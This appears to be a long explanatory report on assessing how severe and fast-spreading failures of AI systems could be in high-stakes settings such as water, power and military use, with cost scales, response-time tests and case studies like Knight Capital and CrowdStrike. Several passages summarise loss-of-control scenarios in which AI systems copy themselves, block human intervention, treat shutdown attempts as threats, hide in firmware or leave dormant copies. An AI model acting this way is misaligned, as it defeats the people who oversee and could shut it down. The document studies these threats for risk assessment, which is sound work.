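The added connection requires a new record because it changes five of the six entries, although the model and the chat window stay the same. A few misread complaints could now lower the pressure across a district before anyone had looked at them. The assistant would also do much the same job as an AI pressure sensor in a water supply, one of the AI Act Service Desk's high-risk examples. Similarly, in a case from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that sorted documents for a public body went from only reading to acting once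 it could send email.

Most additions matter far less. If the company gave the assistant a page of holiday opening hours, the assessor would need to amend only one line. A change of model is harder to judge from the record, because all six answers could stay the same. Stix and colleagues recommend a reassessment when a more capable model replaces the old one, since the new model may be able to do more with the same access.

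## Judging how bad a failure could be

The record of a setting lists what an AI system can change and what depends on it. To judge severity, an assessor assumes the system has malfunctioned, however unlikely that seems, and uses the record to work out whom the failure would hurt and how badly. To judge persistence, the assessor asks how hard it would be to stop the system and, separately, to interrupt any harm already under way.

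At the water company, the manager on duty can switch off the assistant within five minutes, but residents who have read that their water is safe will keep drinking it until someone tells them otherwise, which could take days. An assessor who recorded the persistence as five minutes would leave out the time it takes to warn residents.

Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists the infrastructure an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Shutting some of these down could contain the system, but a power cut would also stop life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore counts the harm from containment as part of the harm from the incident. By the same reasoning, if a hospital can stop a faulty AI system only by disconnecting its patient records, the severity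 estimate should include the harm from a day without records. Gruetzemacher also warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies that restart once people lift the restrictions, so switching it off once may not end the incident.

### Twelve scenarios on a dollar scale

To compare different kinds of failure, Stix and colleagues estimated the cost in dollars of each of their 12 concrete scenarios, using either a published estimate or their own rough calculation. In one scenario, an AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons around the world. The researchers assumed this would cost as much as COVID-19, or $14.4 trillion. In another, AI systems running the electricity grid impose blackouts. The researchers assumed that 5–15% of demand in the United States and the European Union went unmet for three months, then multiplied the missing electricity by its value to customers to get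 $2.26 trillion.

They then placed each cost on a scale from 0 to 100:

*score = 100 × log10(dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)*

The log10 of a number is the power of ten that gives it, so the log10 of a billion is 9. A loss of $1 scores 0. A loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points, whether from $1,000 to $10,000 or from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The table applies the formula to seven of their estimates.

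| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial institutions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes many Americans anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
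| An AI system locks people out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity becomes extinct | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The scores are easy to misread as percentages. The pandemic scores only four points less than extinction, although more than 5 billion people survive it, and a loss of $1,000 scores 20. The scale is useful for sorting failures by order of magnitude, but an assessor needs the dollar amounts for the expected-harm formula.

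The split between eight Bounded scenarios and four Strict ones also depends on which scenarios were easy to price. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually simple to price, and they did so by averaging the world's total wealth and a published estimate based on the value of a life. They left out some other scenarios that were too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. Two of the four Strict scenarios came from works about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which discuss extinction as one form it could take. If Stix and colleagues had tried to price a future in which people survive without power, they might not have found a number. The sample is also narrow, since the 12 scenarios came from only eight works, two of which supplied half of them.

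### Where to draw the line

The AI industry has no ready-made threshold for a "severe" failure. Somani and colleagues reported in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues based their threshold of $1.4 billion, which scores 62, on a $1 billion threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), adjusted for inflation.

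DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) used several thresholds. The $1 billion figure applied to cyberattacks on data. For earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires, the threshold was $100 million. A cyberattack with physical effects counted if it cost $100 million or killed one person. With the same adjustment for inflation, $100 million becomes about $140 million, which moves the line down to 55. Those seven points represent a tenfold difference in money.

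The 12 scenarios cannot show which line is better, because all of them are above both. The cheapest costs $3 billion and scores 64. (Stix and colleagues give the lowest cost as $30 billion in a footnote, but their table has $3 billion.) The choice does affect real settings, because a failure that would cost $500 million is severe under the lower line but not under the higher one.

The lower threshold fits better wherever an AI system controls machinery, because a malfunction at a power company resembles a cyberattack on physical infrastructure much more than one on data. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of DHS's economic thresholds, which makes sense for deciding which events count as loss of control. But if the threshold for deciding which settings need safeguards is too high, dangerous settings will go without them. A lower threshold does subject more organisations to the extra scrutiny.

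DHS used these figures to choose which events to study, not to separate tolerable harm from intolerable harm, and based them on expert judgement and the data it had. It considered only events with a distinct beginning and end, which would have excluded the email assistant, whose effects build up over years. The figures are also old. RAND designed a newer method for DHS (*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, 2018), and in March 2025 the White House ordered a new National Risk Register, so a policymaker should look for a more recent national threshold before adjusting one from 2011.

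### What a dollar figure misses

Stix and colleagues defend economic cost as a standardised and readily available measure. Disasters usually cost more when they hurt more people and hurt them more badly, and they cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes to support this. They call cost the most tractable measure they could find, though not necessarily the best. This is a fairly good defence of using cost to judge severity. Cost is enough to show that a pandemic is worse than a bank theft, and it allows a rough comparison between failures that have little else in common.

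Dollar cost is a much weaker measure of persistence than of severity. Stix and colleagues point out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more, but a failure that is over in a minute can also cost a lot. The scenarios rarely included information on how hard the harm would be to stop, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. All 12 points on their chart therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the chart contains no more information than a list of costs. They consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these scenarios, though they list cases where the two diverge as a subject for future research.

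Their table seems to contain such a case. The email assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to each other. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would give an anxiety disorder to an extra 1% of the 274 million adults in the United States, at a medical cost of $2,305 each, or $6.32 billion a year. The thieving AI system costs $3 billion, so it ranks lower. But the email company could withdraw its product as soon as it understood the problem. The thieving system would rank first by how hard it is to stop, because it has copied itself onto other computers, pays people to help it, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

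Deaths are hard to express in dollars because the result depends on the value assigned to each life. For the engineered pandemic, Stix and colleagues used $50,000 a life. The choice hardly affects their classification, since billions of deaths put the pandemic far above the threshold at any plausible value. But at $50,000 a life, a failure in a hospital would have to kill 28,000 people to reach $1.4 billion, compared with 140 people at $10 million a life.

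Cost also depends on how much people own. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's yearly output. To estimate the cost of the infrastructure scenario, Stix and colleagues applied that percentage to the yearly output of the whole United States and got $25.4 trillion. They had to scale by output because the same destruction costs less in a poorer place, although the people there may be less able to recover. An assessor who compares raw dollar losses tends to underrate failures in settings that serve poor people.

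Lost rights and institutions often have no price. Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control could leave humanity permanently marginalised without causing extinction. Stix and colleagues leave open how to quantify that. The problem also arises in ordinary government work. If an AI system wrongly removed thousands of people from the electoral roll a week before a vote, correcting the list might cost very little, but nobody could give those people their votes back.

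### Counting people, time and reversibility

DHS avoided the problem by assessing deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage separately instead of converting them all into money. It judged that combining them was infeasible. The rankings differed by measure. In a 2015 draft of DHS's *Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, pandemic influenza caused the most expected deaths among natural hazards and accidents, while hurricanes probably caused the largest direct economic losses.

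Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. An earlier method, in the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies*, took the mean of five scores. A mean can obscure the most important score. For example, an emergency that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average 1.8. Combined scores can also obscure differences in recovery time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes two cyberattacks with the same overall impact score, but a water company could take several months to recover from one, while restoring information after the other could take years.

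Persistence is how long the harm keeps growing, recovery time is how long people take to restore what they lost, and *reversibility* is whether they can ever restore it. The coding agent that wiped a production database was easy to stop, so the failure's persistence was low. Recovery time depends on the backups, and if there are none the loss is irreversible. An assessment should record the three separately because they call for different safeguards. For example, a better off switch can reduce persistence, but it can't help an organisation recover data it never backed up.

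*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader scale. For the paper, 272 experts rated AI risks in several anonymous rounds. The scale has five levels of severity, with examples for ten kinds of harm. Examples at the fourth level, "severe", include several cities without power, a breakdown of democratic institutions, a privacy breach affecting more than a million people, and the extinction of a species. An assessor can therefore recognise a severe loss of rights without giving it a monetary value.

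Saeri and colleagues warn that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count. The thresholds do weigh deaths against money inconsistently. The severe level begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with $1 million, while the catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. Financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion also belong to no level.

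The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two settings. Suppose one AI system controls a city's water pumps and another updates a national land registry. The table gives invented figures for a bad failure in each.

| Measure | Water pumps | Land registry |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | None |
| People without an essential service | 600,000 for three days | None |
| Economic cost | $90 million | $400 million |
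| Time to recover | One week | Three years |
| What people cannot restore | The lives lost | Some homes sold on the basis of false records |

The water cost assumes a loss of $50 per person per day, and the registry cost assumes 40,000 ownership disputes at $10,000 each. The registry failure costs more and takes longer to recover from, but the pump failure causes more deaths and leaves more people without a service. A policymaker who used a single cost threshold of $140 million would classify only the registry failure as severe, and a threshold of $1.4 billion would exclude both.

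A safer method is to set a threshold for each measure and call a failure severe if it crosses any of them. DHS did this for cyberattacks on infrastructure, with thresholds of one death or $100 million. Under that rule, both failures in the table are severe. But each added measure gives a setting another way to qualify, so a long list of measures with low thresholds would make almost everything severe.

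Deaths are the hardest measure to set a threshold for. A threshold of one death is too low, since nearly every hospital and vehicle would qualify. Saeri and colleagues' severe level starts at 100, which would exclude the 20 deaths at the water company. The British register rates both cyberattacks above as only "moderate", although either could kill up to 200 people. No study can determine the right number, because it depends on how much harm a society is prepared to accept. A policymaker can at least publish the threshold, check which settings would change class if it were ten times higher or lower, and examine those settings more closely.

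### Ranges and the worst credible case

A single number makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Stix and colleagues' estimate of $13.3 trillion for the AI system that locks people out of infrastructure is the average of two figures, $1.28 trillion based on Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion based on Hurricane Maria. The average comes almost entirely from the higher figure, and would still have been $12.7 trillion if the lower one had been zero. The range is more informative. In this case both ends are far above any proposed threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the failure would exceed it.

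DHS gave low and high bounds with each best estimate and compared risks only to within a factor of about ten. A range can still mislead when experts split into two groups. Some experts thought a severe solar storm would shut down the US electricity grid for days, while others expected large parts of it to be down for months or years. Hardly anyone held a view in between, so DHS presented the two figures as alternative best estimates. An assessor whose experts divide like this should record both views and find out what the experts disagree about.

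The assessor also needs a worst credible case. The UK Health Security Agency uses a similar idea, the *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which it describes as the worst plausible form of a risk, not a prediction of the most likely outcome. For pandemics, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms.

The figures for the water pumps could be a worst credible case, in which the system misreads a few complaints during a heatwave and lowers the pressure across the city. Dirty water seeps into the pipes, and engineers need three days to flush them. A more typical failure might affect anywhere from 5,000 people for two hours to 60,000 people for a day, with no deaths and a cost of about $20,000 to $3 million. The full entry would read: "usually $20,000 to $3 million and no deaths; at worst, $90 million and 20 deaths".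 It should include the assumptions, so that an engineer who knows the pipes can point out any that are wrong.

The worst credible case shows whether a failure in the setting could be severe. The expected-harm formula uses the average loss from a severe event instead, because using the worst case would overstate the expected harm.

An analyst can always make a case worse by adding another misfortune, such as a fire at the control room on the same day. It is sensible to stop when the next misfortune would be a coincidence rather than a result of the malfunction or of conditions that occur regularly, such as a heatwave. Failures in other copies of the same system are often not coincidences. Thirty other water companies use the same assistant, and if they all connected it to their pumps, one faulty update could affect every city at once. If the cities were of similar size, the worst credible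 case would rise from $90 million to about $2.8 billion, twice the higher of the two lines.

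## Judging whether a failure would spread before people could stop it

The worst credible case assumes that a malfunction grows. Whether it would depends on how fast the failure spreads through the setting and how fast people can respond. Much of the theory about this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, he looked for the features that let a small local failure bring down a whole system, and he identified two in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

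*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins retells one of Perrow's examples, in which a fire that began with a coffee maker on a passenger aircraft unexpectedly led to brake failure. The crew put the fire out, but it reignited twice during the descent. They could not dump fuel, so the aircraft was 21,000 pounds overweight when it landed at night without flaps, reverse thrust or anti-skid protection. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

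*Tight coupling* means there is no slack between the parts of a system, so a change in one quickly changes the others. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a line fails, its electricity moves onto other lines at once, whether or not they can carry it. Air traffic control has more slack because controllers keep enough space between aircraft to correct most mistakes in time.

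Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have some accidents that nobody can prevent. Complexity means two or more failures will eventually combine in a way no designer foresaw. Tight coupling means the effects spread before operators have worked out what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of metal, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. He thought society should perhaps do without such a system if it could also cause a catastrophe.

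*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) applies the term "normal accident" only to accidents in which everyone had tried hard to be safe. In 1984 Perrow had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he blamed both Chernobyl and Fukushima on management failures and counted neither as a normal accident. Complexity and coupling had made them worse without causing them. The theory therefore explains the start of few famous disasters, but it is more useful for explaining how they spread, which is what an assessor needs to judge.

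### What counts in an operator's favour

Other researchers objected that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, grid management and firefighting teams, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They attributed the good safety records to leaders who prioritised both safety and performance, staff with the authority to act on the spot, close study of near misses, and plenty of backups. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described carrier flight operations as so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task involved.

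Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these organisations are safe because they have slack. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits what passes between them. A carrier in peacetime, when the researchers observed it, can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues add that the organisations are not complex in Perrow's sense either, since the reliability researchers themselves credited them with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. That is harder to reconcile with what Rochlin and colleagues wrote about carriers, though an organisation can understand its machinery well even if no one person knows every task. The point about slack holds whether or not the organisations are complex in Perrow's sense.

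Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered backups the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts, or prepare for failures whose causes they cannot predict, as when they equip a ship with lifeboats. Perrow's later position is similar. He recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next, and would have abandoned only the systems he thought nobody could divide up, such as existing nuclear plants.

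The disagreement affects whether a good operator should lower a setting's class. On Perrow's view, a complex and tightly coupled setting stays dangerous however well people run it. On the other view, two hospitals with identical systems could deserve different classes because one has better-trained staff. An assessor can check slack much more easily than culture, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. Slack is also more likely to outlast a change of management, as a tank that holds six hours of water would. It seems reasonable to let proven slack lower the escalation probability, and to credit good staff only as far as they measurably shorten the response.

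### Time to harm and time to respond

An assessor can turn the theory into a test by comparing two times. The *time to harm* runs from the AI system's first wrong action to the point at which serious harm becomes irreversible. The *response time* is how long people need to stop it:

*response time = time to notice + time to understand + time to get authority + time to act*

If the response time is longer than the time to harm, people will be too late. Tight coupling shortens the time to harm, and complexity lengthens the response time, mainly by making the failure harder to understand.

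The table applies the test to the water pumps and the land registry, whose failures could both be severe. The figures are invented.

| | Water pumps | Land registry |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 minutes | 7 days |
| Understand | 20 minutes | 5 days |
| Get authority | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Act | 10 minutes | 2 days |
| **Response time** | 55 minutes | 17 days |
| **Time to harm** | 30 minutes | 40 days |

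At the water company, dirty water reaches taps after 30 minutes, but no one can restore the pressure until 25 minutes later. The failure is also hard to recognise because engineers would expect pressure to fall after a real burst pipe. The falling pressure makes more residents complain, the assistant interprets those complaints as more burst pipes, and the controls lower the pressure again.

The registry has 23 days to spare because a false entry does little harm until someone relies on it to sell a home. That margin depends on a weekly audit. With a monthly audit, a false entry could go unnoticed for 30 days, which would raise the response time to 40 days and eliminate the margin.

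The time a failure takes to spread and the time people take to stop it both vary, so a single comparison can mislead. Suppose the water company installs a pressure alarm and lets the engineer on duty override the assistant without asking anyone. Noticing now takes 2 minutes, understanding 10 and acting 10, which leaves 8 minutes to spare. At night the engineer is at home and needs another 20 minutes, so the response comes 12 minutes too late. If a third of malfunctions happen at night, about a third will escalate, even though the company passes the test on a typical day. That fraction is a first estimate of the escalation probability in the expected-harm formula.

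An automatic limit can work faster than any person. If a physical limit on the pumps kept the pressure from falling below a safe level, the engineers' response time would matter much less. An assessor should count such a limit only if it works independently of the AI system and someone has tested it.

### Three failures that spread

The following three failures show how quickly problems can spread through connected systems, though none involved a misbehaving AI model. They cannot show how often a malfunction escalates, since they are well known because they spread.

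#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software activated a program on that server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

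Knight stopped the orders after 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The damage also reached other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved more than 10%.

Knight's senior staff saw unusually large positions as soon as the market opened. They took much longer to understand the cause, because the account held positions from several sources and the monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old program on those servers too.

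Knight could have started responding earlier. Beginning at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because staff did not usually review messages of that type. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, so this was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense.

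#### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update contained 21 fields of data where the software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed them. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had affected nearly 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks, police departments and emergency call centres, according to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. The true number of devices may be higher, because Microsoft counted only those whose owners had shared crash reports, according to *Lasting Impact of CrowdStrike Update Outage*, a blog post by the security vendor Tufin.

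Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had passed the failure on, so this was a common-cause failure. It became a cascade only when organisations that relied on those computers could no longer provide their own services. The distinction matters for safeguards because cutting the connections between two hospitals would not have protected either of them.

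Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, called for manual repair of each one. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. Its customers suffered most of the harm, in cancelled services and lost staff time.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but the faulty file went out through a separate, faster channel. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases on that channel too and gave customers more control over them. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, and had found the fault as quickly as it did, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

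#### The North American blackout of 2003

The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (2004) traces the blackout of 14 August 2003 to Ohio. Alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy failed early in the afternoon, and its operators did not realise they were losing high-voltage lines, several of which had sagged into trees. Shortly after 4 p.m. another major line failed, and its load shifted to nearby lines and overwhelmed them. Within about seven minutes, the cascade had cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It stopped partly because the disturbance weakened with distance, and partly because some areas had separated from the failing grid and could balance their own supply and demand. The Task Force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

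Seven minutes was too short for anyone to coordinate a response across two countries. But the Task Force found that operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting power to part of the Cleveland and Akron area before that last line failed. The useful time to respond was therefore the hour or so before the cascade became visible, and an assessor would need to look for safeguards in that period rather than after the lights went out.

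### Failures that only coincide

Failures that happen close together may not have caused one another. If five large organisations, including a bank and an airline, have outages in the same week, the timing alone is weak evidence that one outage set off the others.

Clusters like this can arise by chance. If large outages happened independently at an average of 100 a year (an invented rate), five or more would fall in the same week two or three times a year. Clusters can also result from organisations being under the same pressure. For example, if all five were hurrying to fix newly discovered software flaws, each might break its own systems without affecting the others.

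An investigator should call a series of failures a cascade only if they can name the connection through which each failure caused the next and show that the timing is consistent with it. The failures of FirstEnergy's lines meet this standard because engineers can calculate how much electricity shifted to the remaining lines each time one failed.

### Mapping what depends on what

The record of a setting already lists the systems the AI can change. To map the dependencies, an assessor identifies what relies on each of those systems, then what relies on the services that would fail next. For each connection, the assessor should note how long the dependent service can run without it and who can cut it. The assessor can stop following a path when the next service has a working alternative or can run long enough that people would certainly intervene before it failed.

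The time to harm is the sum of the delays along the fastest path a failure can take. Suppose a city's water supply fails and a hospital has a tank that will last six hours. A data centre that uses the same supply for cooling can run for three hours, and ambulance dispatchers who depend on the data centre can work from printed maps for one more hour. The failure would reach the ambulances after four hours, two hours before the hospital ran out of water, even though the water company has never dealt with the ambulance service.

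The map also has to show what the AI system itself depends on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that AI increasingly helps to run power, transport and communications networks, while its own data centres depend on power, water and telecommunications. The water company's assistant might run in a data centre that relies on the company's water for cooling. A drop in water pressure could then disable the assistant while people were still trying to find out what it had done.

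Shared AI providers are easy to miss. A water company, an ambulance service and a hospital may buy three different products without knowing that all three send their requests to one provider's model. Each organisation's own map of its dependencies would look safe, because the shared model only becomes visible when the maps are combined. An outage at the provider would stop all three products at once. After a faulty update, they would keep running but all give bad answers, which is harder to notice. A backup product doesn't help in either case if it uses the same model.

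An assessor can ask each supplier which model, cloud service and network its product uses, and whether the backup uses the same ones. Only a regulator or another body with access to many organisations' answers can map the dependencies they share. That map would need frequent updates, because a supplier can change the model a product uses without renaming the product.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. Response times in the time-to-stop test can therefore grow even if nothing else about the setting changes. For example, if the last engineer who has run the pumps by hand retires, the map should no longer include manual operation as a fallback.

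### Hazard analysis and exercises

A map of where a failure could spread does not show why people might fail to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people and machines control one another. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, marking who can give which commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what might cause that.

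In one example, an oversight team orders an AI system shut down only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may have been sitting in a queue. Both delays can happen when every component is working, so a method that looks only for broken components could miss them. At the water company, the same analysis would show that the pressure alarm goes to the control room, while the manager who can stop the assistant sees only the chat window.

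Knight's order system had a similar flaw. One part of it had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the server that was still trading. In its own review, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the trading server malfunctioned.

Hazard analysis finds possible failures but doesn't show how likely they are. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the failures they found, because the public record contains too little data on frequency and consequences. Their method also depends on analysts drawing the right controls and connections. If nobody knows that two products share a model, analysts will not see that the products can fail together.

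Exercises can uncover some of what the analysts missed. Stix and colleagues recommend assessing cascades in both ordinary and high-stakes settings through threat modelling (working out in advance how harm could come about) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). An unannounced drill at the water company could measure how long the night engineer takes and whether anyone answers the phone. Those measurements should replace the estimates in the time-to-stop test.

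An organisation cannot safely let a full cascade run through a live water supply, and a simulation includes only the connections its designers know about. A few successful drills are also weak evidence that staff would catch a real failure, since staff who would miss one in five would still pass five drills in a row about a third of the time.

Exercises can themselves cause damage. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's procedures but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders into the market, and ten months later one of them did.

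## Critical infrastructure and the military as high-stakes settings

Critical infrastructure and the military are at the top of most lists of high-stakes settings, but both are environments that include harmless uses of AI, such as sorting old paperwork. An assessor therefore has to consider whether a failure in each use could be severe and whether it would escalate before people could stop it.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

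The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or ..." of them would debilitate security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This is close to a test of severity, but it leaves out how fast a failure would spread. It also concerns systems that stop working, whereas a malfunctioning AI system may keep infrastructure running badly, for example by letting a water plant deliver contaminated water.

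Officials turn such definitions into lists of sectors, and the lists differ. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, names 11 sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, management of information technology services, public administration and space. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency omits some of these, as Stix and colleagues note, and space is the clearest example. Its list adds dams, the defence industrial base, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste.

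Some of the disagreement is about labels. For example, Europe classifies nuclear power stations under energy because they generate electricity. The treatment of space matters more. A company that runs navigation satellites belongs to a critical sector in Europe but has no sector of its own in the United States, although the same ships and aircraft would lose their signal if the satellites failed. A policymaker who uses a list as a first filter would do better to combine the European and US lists.

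### Three stories from one blog post

Stix and colleagues used four concrete scenarios, two about infrastructure and two about the military, to infer that both settings are high-stakes. Three of the four come from *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), a blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, so together the scenarios provide less independent evidence than four from separate sources would.

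In the first, US utilities hand AI systems more and more control of the electricity grid, but the systems optimise for the wrong target and impose longer and more frequent blackouts. Households respond by buying batteries, which increases demand, and the systems then restrict battery production. By 2028 some systems block human intervention altogether. Governments eventually remove AI from infrastructure, and public services get worse.

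The second is the story in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity system reduces incidents so well that every sector adopts it. The system then starts to treat slow human decisions as a risk and shutdown attempts as threats. It is hard to remove because it survives in firmware (the software built into hardware) and in backups.

In the military scenario, an AI system that coordinates US forces misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. The mistake kills nobody, but China responds quickly, both sides mobilise AI-directed forces, and other countries in the region deploy autonomous defences with little oversight. The systems use incompatible models to assess threats, and skirmishes become common.

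Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is coherent, and they let experts check each link separately. A grid engineer, for example, could say whether any one system would ever control both power plants and consumer demand. However, scenarios do not establish how likely the chain is. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If the blackout story needs five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance. Other routes could lead to the same blackout, though, so the low probability of one story is not very reassuring. Kalra and Boudreaux set the drone incident in late 2025, and the date passed without it, but that is little evidence about the risk in later years.

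The estimated costs are far beyond past experience. Stix and colleagues put the cost of the blackouts in the RAND story at $2.26 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion. (Their table gives the lower figure as $0.82 billion, but 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each comes to $820 billion.) GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage, less than a twentieth of that midpoint, would require a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. But GovAI studied people who attack a grid with AI's help, and a system that already ran the power plants would not have to break in, so the difficulty of an attack is only weak evidence against the RAND story.

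*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly, et al., 2025), another RAND study, used game theory to examine how the spread of AI would affect an electrical grid. It found that the spread of AI could make the grid less efficient if nothing constrained the available actions, enough participants used AI, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. The model is about efficiency rather than blackouts, but an operator or regulator can check whether these conditions hold and change the first by limiting what the AI systems may do.

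Scenarios also help people rehearse decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials and recommended a response to a robot insurgency. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a government's plans even if the insurgency is very unlikely.

### From billing to running the grid

Actual use of AI is less dramatic than the scenarios, but it is moving towards the operations in them. After a year of research, Pendleton and colleagues concluded in December 2026 that US infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle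 with. They want safeguards now because removing AI later could be prohibitively expensive.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes more modest uses at electricity companies, such as deciding which equipment to maintain first and forecasting demand. Uneven results and a lack of auditable records are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The two accounts are compatible if AI has so far entered core operations mainly as an adviser. The missing records matter either way, because engineers who cannot reconstruct what a system did will take longer to understand and stop a failure.

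Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a faulty model might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where a faulty control system might cut off power or water. The contrast is fair, but it owes as much to the uses as to the sectors. An AI system that released a bank's payments could do far more damage than a fraud alert, and one that drafted a utility's bills could do far less than a control system. The same spread exists inside a single electricity company:

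| Use | Could a failure be severe? | Would it outrun the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting customers' bills | Unlikely | No, staff can correct the bills |
| Ranking transformers for repair | Yes, if a failing one is ranked last | Usually not, because most faults develop slowly |
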